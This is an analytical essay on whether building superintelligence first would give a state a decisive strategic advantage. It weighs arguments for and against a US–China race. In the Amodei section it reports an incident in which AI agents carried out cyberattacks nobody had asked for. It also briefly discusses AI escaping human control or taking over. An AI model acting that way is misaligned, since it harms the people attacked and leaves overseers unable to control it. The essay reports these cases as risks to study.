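# Decisive strategic advantage and the case for racing to superintelligence

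## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else large enough to let its holder take control of the world. Many people who expect superintelligent AI within years believe that the first country to build it will gain such an advantage. If they are right, the country that finishes second will keep its independence only as long as the winner allows. Otherwise, finishing second would be expensive and perhaps dangerous for a while, but the country could recover, as it could from being late to develop jet engines.

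Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, calls superintelligence decisive in the same sense as nuclear weapons were, and adds that its owner might be able to change a foreign regime without bloodshed. Neither says how large a lead a decisive advantage requires, and other writers who have tried to say so disagree.

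### Superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that it might surpass people as much as people surpass frogs or fieldmice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

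The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI research is itself a cognitive task. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, that its successors would be better still, and that humans would soon be far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues include chip design and manufacture in this process, as well as software, and think AI coding agents are arguably an early stage of it.

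How long the climb takes matters a lot for the race, and the vocabulary is a bit of a mess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set the terms of the debate, distinguished three speeds of "takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence. Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 6*, gives them as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Bostrom reasoned about speed with a simple ratio:

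$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself. If that effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant and linearly when recalcitrance rises in the same proportion. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

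Grace does not think the argument holds. A project reaches the crossover only when it supplies most of its own inputs, and ordinary firms supply far less than that. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their hours searching the web, a search engine that works 10% faster saves the company 0.05% of its working time. The example is dated, since coding agents do a much larger share of an AI laboratory's work than a search engine did. But her concern that a project might have to grow very large before it could drive its own progress still applies.

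Later writers define takeoff speeds differently. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA and the blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, both describe a slow takeoff as one that lasts months or years. Pimpale reserves "fast" for hours to weeks. They would therefore call an eighteen-month takeoff slow, while Bostrom would call it moderate. Pimpale expects large language models to produce a slow takeoff at best, because each generation needs a long training run. In a fast takeoff, the first project could gain technology that would otherwise be decades away. In a slow one, several projects may advance together, with none getting far ahead of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, disputes this last inference in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019).

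### Bostrom's definition and the singleton

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the same 2014 book. Mateusz, writing for the think tank Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition that an actor has such an advantage when it possesses "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor could be a company or the AI system itself, but in the case for racing it is a state.

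Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. One route he described amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, though the term came later. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology uses its superiority to keep everyone else from catching up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) applies this idea to AI specifically, describing a holder that forcibly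 stops all other AI programs and becomes permanently dominant.

A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity that an actor has, while a singleton is a condition of the world. A state might have the capacity and not use it, in which case no singleton forms. A singleton might also arise without domination. Bostrom's example is a self-enforcing moral code that spreads until everybody follows it.

According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, and may require safety from every existing or future attack. A state that could wreck all its rivals but would be wrecked in return does not dominate them. The entry also notes that the standard changes over time, since technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

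### Military, economic and operational versions

Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to domination. A state has a second-strike capability when enough of its nuclear forces can survive an attack to retaliate. A disarming first strike destroys or disables a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. When neither of two nuclear rivals can carry out such a strike, each knows that attacking would lead to its own destruction. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction.

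Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, define a narrower concept that takes this obstacle into account. A decisive military advantage, in their sense, is the ability to defeat any rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent, with losses the winner would accept. Superintelligence could confer this advantage only if it raised military capability very rapidly or discontinuously, since rivals could match a gradual rise with their own projects. It would also have to prevent a nuclear power from credibly threatening retaliation. Their standard for acceptable losses is strict. The United States might win an all-out war with China, they write, but it is not willing to risk losing one major American city. On their account, the owner of a superintelligence has no decisive military advantage if deterrence still works, even if it has superior drones.

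*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, is about economic growth rather than weapons. Better AI allows a country to use AI more widely in its economy. Wider use improves the AI and earns money, which buys more hardware. A decisive economic advantage exists when such feedback keeps widening the gap until nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large external shock. The definition has no threshold, though Sytsma uses a hundredfold income gap as a marker of severity when sorting simulated outcomes. It also has no military criterion, so a country with a hundredth of its rival's income could still have nuclear submarines at sea.

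Pimpale wanted a test that an analyst could apply to a particular weapon or plan. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage under this test if it could, acting alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing to develop its own, and if it might plausibly have the political will to do so. Pimpale reasons that such an actor will eventually dominate its rivals. Conquest isn't required, so an enforceable treaty with harsh penalties for defectors would qualify, and would give the advantage jointly to the countries that led it. The test is stricter than Bostrom's in one respect, because it takes willingness into account. Pimpale argues that a pathogen that killed 99% of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but that no democracy would regard it as an option.

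### Being first, being ahead, being able and being willing

Arguments for racing tend to assume that whoever is first will be ahead, that whoever is ahead will be able to dominate, and that whoever is able to dominate will do so. Each of these assumptions needs its own support.

Being first means reaching a milestone before anyone else. It guarantees at most what Sytsma calls a "first-mover advantage", an initial lead of limited duration. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, but twelve years later Americans walked on the Moon. A competitor is ahead only while it holds a lead, which can shrink or grow over time.

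A large gap may still leave its holder unable to dominate. The Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few nations, as Kokotajlo concedes, but at least a few of them were always at the leading edge, and they kept one another in check. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure and, in his judgement, failed each time to achieve its political goals. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel Island, who have stone-age technology and have met attempts at contact with violence. The island is weak evidence because, as he partly admits, nobody has much to gain by subduing it. The three wars are better evidence, though they reflect willingness as much as ability, since the United States did not use its nuclear weapons in any of them.

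Bostrom distinguished the ability to dominate from the decision to do so. Ben Walker's summary of his argument in Dialogue Review, *Superintelligent takeover*, lists reasons a state might hold back. States dislike large gambles, and hardly any would risk all their territory for a chance to enlarge it by a tenth. Their governments depend on coalitions, which can split during a campaign. The public may also refuse to accept the deaths, expense and loss of moral standing. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 but never used it to impose a world government. Walker adds that a superintelligent system with its own goals might have none of these restraints. A technology that let a state disarm every other country without killing anyone would avoid most of the human, financial and moral losses. It would do less to reduce the fear of failure, because an actor able to take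 over might try and still fail through bad luck, as Kokotajlo observes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

Sytsma, too, leaves political intent out of the definition, so pimpale is in the minority in including it. The minority view has some merit, because a weapon that its owner would never fire, even in revenge, gives the owner little power over anyone. But if willingness counts, a country could awkwardly lose its decisive advantage in an election while all its data centres were still running. It seems cleaner to settle first what a state could do and what it would lose by doing it, and then ask whether its government would accept those losses.

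### Three test cases

The definitions give different verdicts on fairly simple cases.

| Case | Strategic (Bostrom's wording) | Military | Economic | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state can beat everyone, but only by losing several of its own cities | Yes, if enough of it survives to rule | No | Not settled | Depends on who governs |
| A state can dominate every country without nuclear weapons, and none with them | No | No | Not settled | No |
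| A state has a commanding lead that expires in six months | Only if it could win in time | Only if it could disarm its rivals in time | No | Only if it could act in time and might want to |

Bostrom's definition sets no limit on losses, so a state that must sacrifice its own cities to win still has a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz classes certain victory with sizable losses as a lesser, non-decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman also exclude this case, because they consider the loss of even one city too much. Under pimpale's test, the answer depends on the regime. An elected government would almost certainly refuse to accept such losses, but a dictator indifferent to his own population might accept them, and pimpale lists that kind of indifference among the ways mutual assured destruction can break down.

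The state that can dominate only countries without nuclear weapons would have power over more than 180 countries, but not over the whole world. Its nuclear-armed rivals could keep building better AI, so it would also fail the operational test. It would not have solved the problem that motivates an American race, because China is one of those rivals. The facts of these two cases don't settle whether the state has a decisive economic advantage, which depends on whether the income gap with its rivals is growing.

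The six-month lead is the hard case to classify. It cannot be a decisive economic advantage, because it closes by itself; it is close to a textbook first-mover advantage. On the other definitions, whether it is decisive depends on what the holder can finish before the lead closes. If the holder could disarm its rivals and shut down their AI programs in five months, it has a decisive strategic advantage as long as five months remain, and it loses that advantage only if it fails to act. If its factories need two years to turn new designs into weapons, the lead will close before it can win a war. Kokotajlo thinks a lead of somewhere between 0.3 and 3 years would probably be enough in a gradual takeoff. Pimpale points out that the deadline also affects willingness to act, because an actor nearly certain of success has a strong incentive to take the first opportunity before competitors catch up.

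## How the argument runs from short timelines to a race

Advocates of racing rarely set out their whole argument in one place. With the United States as the state that races and China as its rival, the full argument has six premises:

1. Superintelligence is likely within years.
2. The first state to have it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. That state's lead will last long enough for it to use the advantage.
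4. China is trying to build superintelligence and could get there first.
5. A Chinese victory would be intolerable.
6. Racing raises America's chance of being first, at an acceptable risk.

The conclusion is that the United States should race, which here means trying to reach superintelligence before a rival and accepting extra risk to do so. A country can compete hard in AI without taking that extra risk, for example by building data centres, guarding its secrets and using AI in its factories.

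On most definitions, the second premise already includes the third, but it helps to separate them. The second is about what superintelligence could do to an opponent, which is a question of technology and war, while the third is about how soon the opponent gets its own, which depends mostly on copying, theft and chips.

Mateusz divides the case into four theses instead: AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage; an American advantage would be good; America can get one soon enough to make the effort worthwhile; and trying is its best bet, even allowing for how its rivals would react. In Mateusz's experience, people argue about the last thesis and take the other three for granted. The six premises don't establish that racing is the best bet. All six could be true and racing could still be worse than some alternative, such as an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence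 yet, so advocates also have to show that no alternative is better.

### What short timelines leave open

If only the first premise is true, governments have little time to act on superintelligence, but a short timeline alone is no reason to build it rather than ban it, fund safety research or prepare for mass unemployment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes two groups that largely agree on how fast AI will develop but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. One group expects the first state with superintelligence to dominate the world, and the other expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity.

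Adding a hostile rival to the argument isn't enough to justify a race either. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner contrasts superintelligence with hypersonic missiles and stealth aircraft, for which he calls American leadership "highly desirable, but not strictly necessary". A country that falls behind in one or two such technologies can make up for it elsewhere. If superintelligence were like them, China getting it first would be a setback that the United States could offset in the same way.

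The premises about a decisive advantage and a lasting lead make the contest winner-take-all, so a country that finishes two months after the winner loses as completely as one that finishes two years after. In an ordinary competition, second place is still worth a good deal, and falling another month behind makes a country only slightly worse off.

This result requires both premises. The power to dominate is no use to a state whose rivals catch up before it can act. If a lasting lead brought only faster growth and somewhat better weapons, the runner-up would be poorer and less secure, but it would still govern itself.

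### Aschenbrenner's chain

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 chapter is the most complete published version of the argument, because he defends every premise. He thinks AGI by 2027 is plausible and that superintelligence would follow soon after. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could then make a century of military progress in less than a decade, while robot factories produced weapons in enormous numbers. He expects a lead of one to three years to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and compares it with the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

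He expected Western laboratories to stay well ahead of China by default but saw two ways for China to compete. It could outbuild America, since it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire United States has. It could also steal the key algorithms or the weights of a finished model (the numbers a model learns in training, which are all a thief needs to run it). With the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might finish first if it took fewer precautions.

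A dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular uprising, so superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Aschenbrenner says he wants a political system that can correct its mistakes because he doesn't know what the right values are, not because he thinks American values are superior. I think this uncertainty is one of the best reasons to fear a permanent dictatorship, but it also counts against giving such power to any single government.

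Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone who held a decisive strategic advantage would struggle not to use it, and he hopes that America's constitutional tradition would restrain an American winner.

His case that the risk is acceptable depends on the size of the lead. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, but one only two months ahead could not, and would probably rush through without any precautions.

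He considers a treaty but rejects it because the gains from cheating would be too large. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one side could win outright with a secret crash programme. He therefore relies on the premise of a decisive advantage both to argue that victory is necessary and to reject the agreement that might have avoided the need for it. Anyone who doubts the premise has less reason to race and more reason to negotiate.

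Aschenbrenner would have America wait to negotiate until it is clearly going to win the race. America would then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

Theft is a weak point in the argument. If China can copy the weights of the best American model, America's lead lasts about as long as the copying takes. Aschenbrenner knows this, and wants the laboratories secured before anything else. Until they are, any advance they make could also become China's, so the argument supports security first and speed only afterwards. Parrack (2026) makes much the same point more than two years later in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Parrack calls an American lead that China could steal overnight "functionally illusory", and thinks the leading laboratories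 are still not on course to keep out a determined state.

Aschenbrenner is also more confident about the decisive advantage than his evidence allows. He lists things that superintelligence might invent, introduces many of them with "could" or "plausible", and then concludes that the outcome "would simply be no contest". A state with superintelligence would need only some of these inventions to work, so uncertainty about each one doesn't refute his argument. But the list doesn't show that enough of them would arrive before China had its own.

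### Amodei's versions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made several versions of the argument, not all of which reach the same conclusion. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mateusz quotes at length, he proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would do better to accept the same bargain than to compete. Amodei hoped that the democracies might turn their superiority into a durable advantage, and called the optimistic outcome an "eternal 1991".

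Mateusz equates this goal with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which seems too strong, because Amodei does not assume that the first state to build powerful AI will automatically dominate. The coalition has to make a temporary lead last through export controls and diplomacy, and its adversaries have to decide that resistance isn't worth it. Amodei's premise is weaker than Aschenbrenner's and easier to defend, but it also gives less reason to hurry, because much of his strategy is to slow the other side down.

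Three months later Amodei (2025) co-wrote an op-ed for *The Wall Street Journal* that went through the argument more quickly. It forecast that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and able to do work such as designing new weapons. The op-ed presented this as a chance for the incoming Trump administration to secure a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. The forecast gives specific capabilities and a date, but "historic advantage" could mean anything from a strong export industry to military supremacy.

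By the autumn of 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought that even an extra year or two of alignment research, done before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. His first reason is the premise of short timelines, which here supports going slower.

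Amodei kept the rest of the argument. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warns that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for instance with drones. The democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he also rejects "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

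Amodei accepts short timelines, a serious Chinese challenge and the danger of military domination, but he rejects a sprint because he thinks the risks of full speed are too high. Someone can therefore agree with Aschenbrenner about almost everything winning would bring and still disagree about how much risk to accept for it. Amodei's fear of domination still limits how cautious he is willing to be. If a Chinese lead were less dangerous, the democracies could slow down by more than the length of their own lead.

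*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the EA Forum, disputes the premise that a Chinese victory would be intolerable. It notes that Amodei's concern about China rests on its being autocratic and running a high-tech surveillance state, and objects that a government's aggressiveness towards other countries matters more than its form. The distinction is fair, since some autocracies leave their neighbours alone. It is less reassuring if superintelligence makes conquest easy, because a government may have shown restraint in the past to avoid the losses of war.

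### Two calls for a Manhattan Project

Two American bodies concluded that the United States should race, but relied on far fewer of the argument's premises. One of them, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its 2024 annual report that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Mateusz recounts that the journalist Garrison Lovely found no evidence cited in the report for its claims that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive lead. Mateusz thinks the Chinese Communist Party mainly wants particular applications of AI and has not said clearly whether it is pursuing anything more. China could still reach AGI first without having planned to, but a recommendation to race against China should include some evidence that China is also racing.

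*Memos to the President* (January 2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, names two Beijing institutes that openly aim at AGI and cites Xi Jinping's statements that China needs to lead the world in AI by 2030. SCSP recommends several parallel programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, and promises that they can "secure dominance for the next century".

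SCSP doesn't explain how AGI would produce that dominance, and its historical comparisons suggest otherwise. It calls AGI the next general-purpose technology, after the machine age, electrification and digitisation. Those technologies made the leading countries rich, but other countries then adopted them, and electrification gave no country control of the world. The memo also describes failure in fairly mild terms, with America ceding leadership to China "over time". A country that is losing ground over time can still change course, which the loser of a winner-take-all race cannot do. SCSP makes a reasonable case for investing heavily in AI, but that case doesn't support the slogan attached to it.

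### From a better model to domination

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, made the most direct objection to this step in September 2026, calling the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He does agree with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues.

His first complaint is that "leading in AI" can mean many things. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Security depends on gaps in particular capabilities, such as the ability to break into an enemy's weapons systems without the enemy being able to detect the attack or recover from it. Even then, one would have to know whether the gap was large enough to overcome countermeasures, whether the attacker could exploit it at scale, and whether it would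 last beyond the next model release.

He also points out that even with a better model, someone has to obtain the minerals, make the components, run the factories and move the finished drones to the war. And he says Amodei is inconsistent, because he warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that China's systems will obey the Chinese state. This is only partly right. Amodei says that Chinese projects would run serious alignment risks, and that they could dominate democracies if they avoided those risks. So he does consider both possibilities, though he says little about how likely each one is.

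An advocate of racing could reply that Bauschard is thinking about the wrong kind of gap. The gap between a country with superintelligence and one without it would be far larger than the gap between models that trade places on a leaderboard every few months, and a superintelligence might design the factories as well as the drones. This reply works only if one country crosses the threshold while its rival is still far behind. Advocates of racing would also still have to show how AI would produce military dominance, as Bauschard argued they must. Aschenbrenner at least tries to describe how AI would become military power. Amodei's passage on China offers a single example. SCSP names a few threats from rival nations, such as autonomous cyberattack systems and biological weapons platforms, but does not explain how these would add up to dominance.

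### Whether there would be a race without the premise

Countries might race to superintelligence even if it conferred no decisive advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union spent years trying to outdo each other in space, largely to show that their own programmes were more advanced. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that it would be rational for both America and China to keep pushing AI forward because of its economic and military value, unless there was very strong evidence of danger.

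The argument is stronger as a claim about what a country ought to do. A government that races accepts a higher chance of losing control of its own AI, so it needs to show that coming second would be worse than taking that risk. It might try to show this in at least three ways without assuming a decisive advantage.

The advantage could be large but not decisive, such as the ability to win a war while suffering heavy losses. Keeping a rival from gaining such an advantage would justify some risk, but much less than if the advantage were decisive, because the runner-up would keep its independence and could go on catching up. The leader might also find its advantage hard to use. Mateusz notes that America did not try to preserve its advantages by launching a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s or attacking Pyongyang in the early 2000s.

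The case for racing could instead rest on the rival's carelessness. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are working to prevent, which seems like a reason to build superintelligence before they do. However, a safe American superintelligence in one year would not stop China from building an unsafe one the next. To stop China by force, America would need something close to a decisive advantage. It might need less if its own AI could protect it, and Amodei expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones. This is probably the best argument for speed that does not assume domination. But it applies only if the American systems are trustworthy, and the agents that alarmed Amodei belonged to an American company.

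Finally, China might wrongly believe that a decisive advantage exists and race to get it. America would then have good reason to strengthen its defences and to worry about what a frightened rival might do, but no reason to run the same risks for an advantage it could not gain.

### Reasons to compete that remain

Without the premise, a country still has ordinary military reasons to stay near the front. As Bauschard says, if China builds better drones, America needs drones and defences that can match them. This is a reason to close particular gaps and to be able to manufacture and deploy what the laboratories design, but it gives a country little reason to seek a three-month lead in its best model.

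The commercial reasons are similar. A country that fails to use AI in its science and industry could lose productivity, customers and skilled people. These losses would hurt, but they would build up gradually, and a country could anticipate them. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, outlines a minimal American strategy of keeping the lead in computing power for as long as possible, protecting technical secrets, and competing hard on applications. None of these steps requires a company to release or build on a system before it understands what the system will do.

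Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run roughly nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China used half of its computing power for research and America matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else. It could therefore run its research below top speed and still deploy more AI than China. Parrack acknowledges that the advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not pool theirs.

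Another reason to lead is influence over standards. In a 2026 paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies should lead in AI partly because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Amodei similarly writes in *Part 2* that a company's safety practices spread more easily if it is in the lead, because its competitors want the same recruits and customers, but that they still spread to some extent if it isn't. This influence increases gradually with a country's or company's standing, so the runner-up still has some. It also depends on having good practices to copy, which a developer that cut corners to win would lack.

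The last reason, the margin for safety work, is harder to separate from the premise. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead so that America can use part of it for caution. Sprinting now to build that lead could fail in several ways. China may speed up in response, so that the lead doesn't grow and both countries have less time. Accidents can also lose more time than haste gains. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together set OpenAI back by weeks to months. And if every month of lead might be decisive, a government will find it very hard to give any up. A country that expects to survive second place has the simpler option of slowing down for safety even without a lead.

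## How long a lead lasts before rivals catch up

Whether a country can survive coming second depends on how far its capabilities fall behind the winner's, which depends on both the length of the lag and the speed of progress. An army whose tank designs are six months out of date has nearly the same tanks as its enemy. But if AI compressed decades of weapons research into those six months, the same lag would leave the army hopelessly outclassed.

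### Speed-up times lag

Suppose we measure the gap in years of progress at the pace that held before AI accelerated research. The leader then has enough of a lead when

$$\text{speed-up of research} \times \text{lag} \geq \text{gap needed for dominance}$$

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to argue that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology is decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. If research ran ten times faster, a lead of two to three years would produce a gap of that size, and at forty times, six to nine months would be enough.

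Aschenbrenner says a lead of one to three years could be decisive, comparing it to the 20-to-30-year technology gap between the US-led coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. He also forecasts a century of military progress in under a decade, which is somewhat more than ten times the old pace. At that speed, a lead of two to three years would produce a gap of that size, but a one-year lead would produce only about ten years of progress. For a three-month lead to be decisive, research would have to run 80 to 120 times faster. Aschenbrenner's case for a lead of months rests instead on a rapid intelligence explosion. The gap needed against China may also be larger than 30 years, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

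The simple product also assumes that research has been running at the higher speed for the whole of the lag. If it hasn't, the gap is the progress the leader made since it stood where the follower stands now:

$$\text{gap}(t) = \int_{t-L}^{t} s(u)\,du$$

Here $L$ is the lag and $s(u)$ is the speed-up at time $u$. A leader that is six months ahead, and whose research became forty times faster two months ago, has made two months of progress at forty times the old pace and four months at the old pace. Its lead is therefore worth seven years of research at the old pace, well short of twenty. To reach twenty, the leader would have to run at full speed for several more months, during which a rival could steal the results or sabotage the project.

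Research in late 2026 was probably not moving ten times faster. OpenAI reported that November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

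The work that AI can't do limits how much it can speed up a laboratory. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the laboratory would move twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work, and a fortyfold one 97.5%. This calculation is crude, since agents can also run experiments that people wouldn't have had time for, and researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect agents to manage. Still, a success rate that doubles in seven months could make any estimate of the current speed-up obsolete fairly soon.

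### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

A common objection to decisive advantages is that no project can out-innovate the rest of the world combined, so nobody gets far ahead in a gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that the leader doesn't need to out-innovate everyone else combined. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. A great power with a 30-year lead in the industrial era could probably have beaten everyone else, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough in the AI era. Technology projects often have leads of that length.

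Kokotajlo explained how the leader could keep its lead by imagining projects that each choose whether to publish or hoard their discoveries. Every project can use the public ideas, but only the leader can use the ones it has hoarded, so it can stay ahead while producing a small share of the world's new ideas. Britain had tried and failed to stop its industrial techniques from leaving the country. Kokotajlo thought a single AI company could keep secrets more easily than a whole economy, and that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research.

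Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that hoarding technology is expensive. Projects that sell their technology earn money for more research and computing power, and a project that refuses to sell will fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that rich investors or a government could pay for a few years of secrecy. Christiano doubted this for companies but agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war "handily". The case for racing is about competition between major powers, so his concession matters more to it than his objection does.

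Kokotajlo found the worst problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart and accelerate in the same way, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance grows only slightly, and the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind. The wind represents public discoveries. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leading project accounts for only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

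The effect of faster AI progress on a lead depends on who accelerates and how, so multiplying the 2026 lag by the 2030 speed-up won't reliably give the 2030 lead. If both countries accelerate tenfold by using ideas open to both, a seven-month lag shrinks to about three weeks, and the follower is still only seven months behind when measured in progress at the old pace. If each accelerates tenfold through its own work, the lag stays at seven months, but the follower is then nearly six years of progress behind at the old pace. If only the leader accelerates, both the lag and the gap in progress grow.

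Kokotajlo did not give up on the conclusion altogether. He guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain a decisive advantage, though he offered no calculation. He also agreed with a reader that spying might speed up less than technological progress, which would make a decisive advantage more likely now than in earlier technological revolutions. He was unsure whether this would outweigh the effect of shrinking leads.

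### What a follower can copy

Published ideas are the easiest thing to copy. Once a paper describes a new training method, every competent laboratory can try it within weeks, although papers usually leave out the data, much of the code and the failed experiments.

An open-weight model helps a follower catch up because anyone can download, run and modify it. The follower gets a working model without paying to train it, but doesn't get the training data or the ability to build the next model. In 2024, Aschenbrenner gave the example of Yi-34B, a Chinese model that seemed to use the design of Meta's open Llama 2 with a few lines changed. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers also building products on Chinese open models. Using open models can bring a follower level with the best of them, but not with a more capable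 closed model.

A follower can distill a stronger model, even a closed one, by sending it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, Reuters (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

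Rivals who distil a stronger model copy some of its behaviour on the kinds of questions they asked it. They still need chips to train and run their own model, and they cannot distil a model that its owner keeps for internal use.

Theft of the weights has no such limits, since the thief gets the whole model. Stolen algorithms are worth less but could still be very valuable. Aschenbrenner guessed that America's lead in algorithms might soon be equivalent to a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. Neither kind of theft provides any computing power. Parrack estimates that if China stole the best American model, it could run only about a ninth as many copies as the United States. Its research with the model would probably be slower, so China would start falling behind again right after the theft unless it kept stealing.

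Staff who change employers or return to their home country take unwritten know-how with them, such as which promising ideas failed. They can't take the chips, and they don't take the model weights unless they steal them.

Secrecy does not stop rivals from making discoveries on their own. In *America First*, the blogger mtslive writes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 was clearly also borrowing from American models. A follower that makes its own discoveries may not need the leader's help, but it needs computing power to test its ideas.

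None of these channels supplies computing power, and companies differ widely in how much they have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in a year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. This is a serious handicap, but it doesn't rule out catching up. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Huawei's chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and that China could pay more. He admitted that it was an open question how many such chips China could make.

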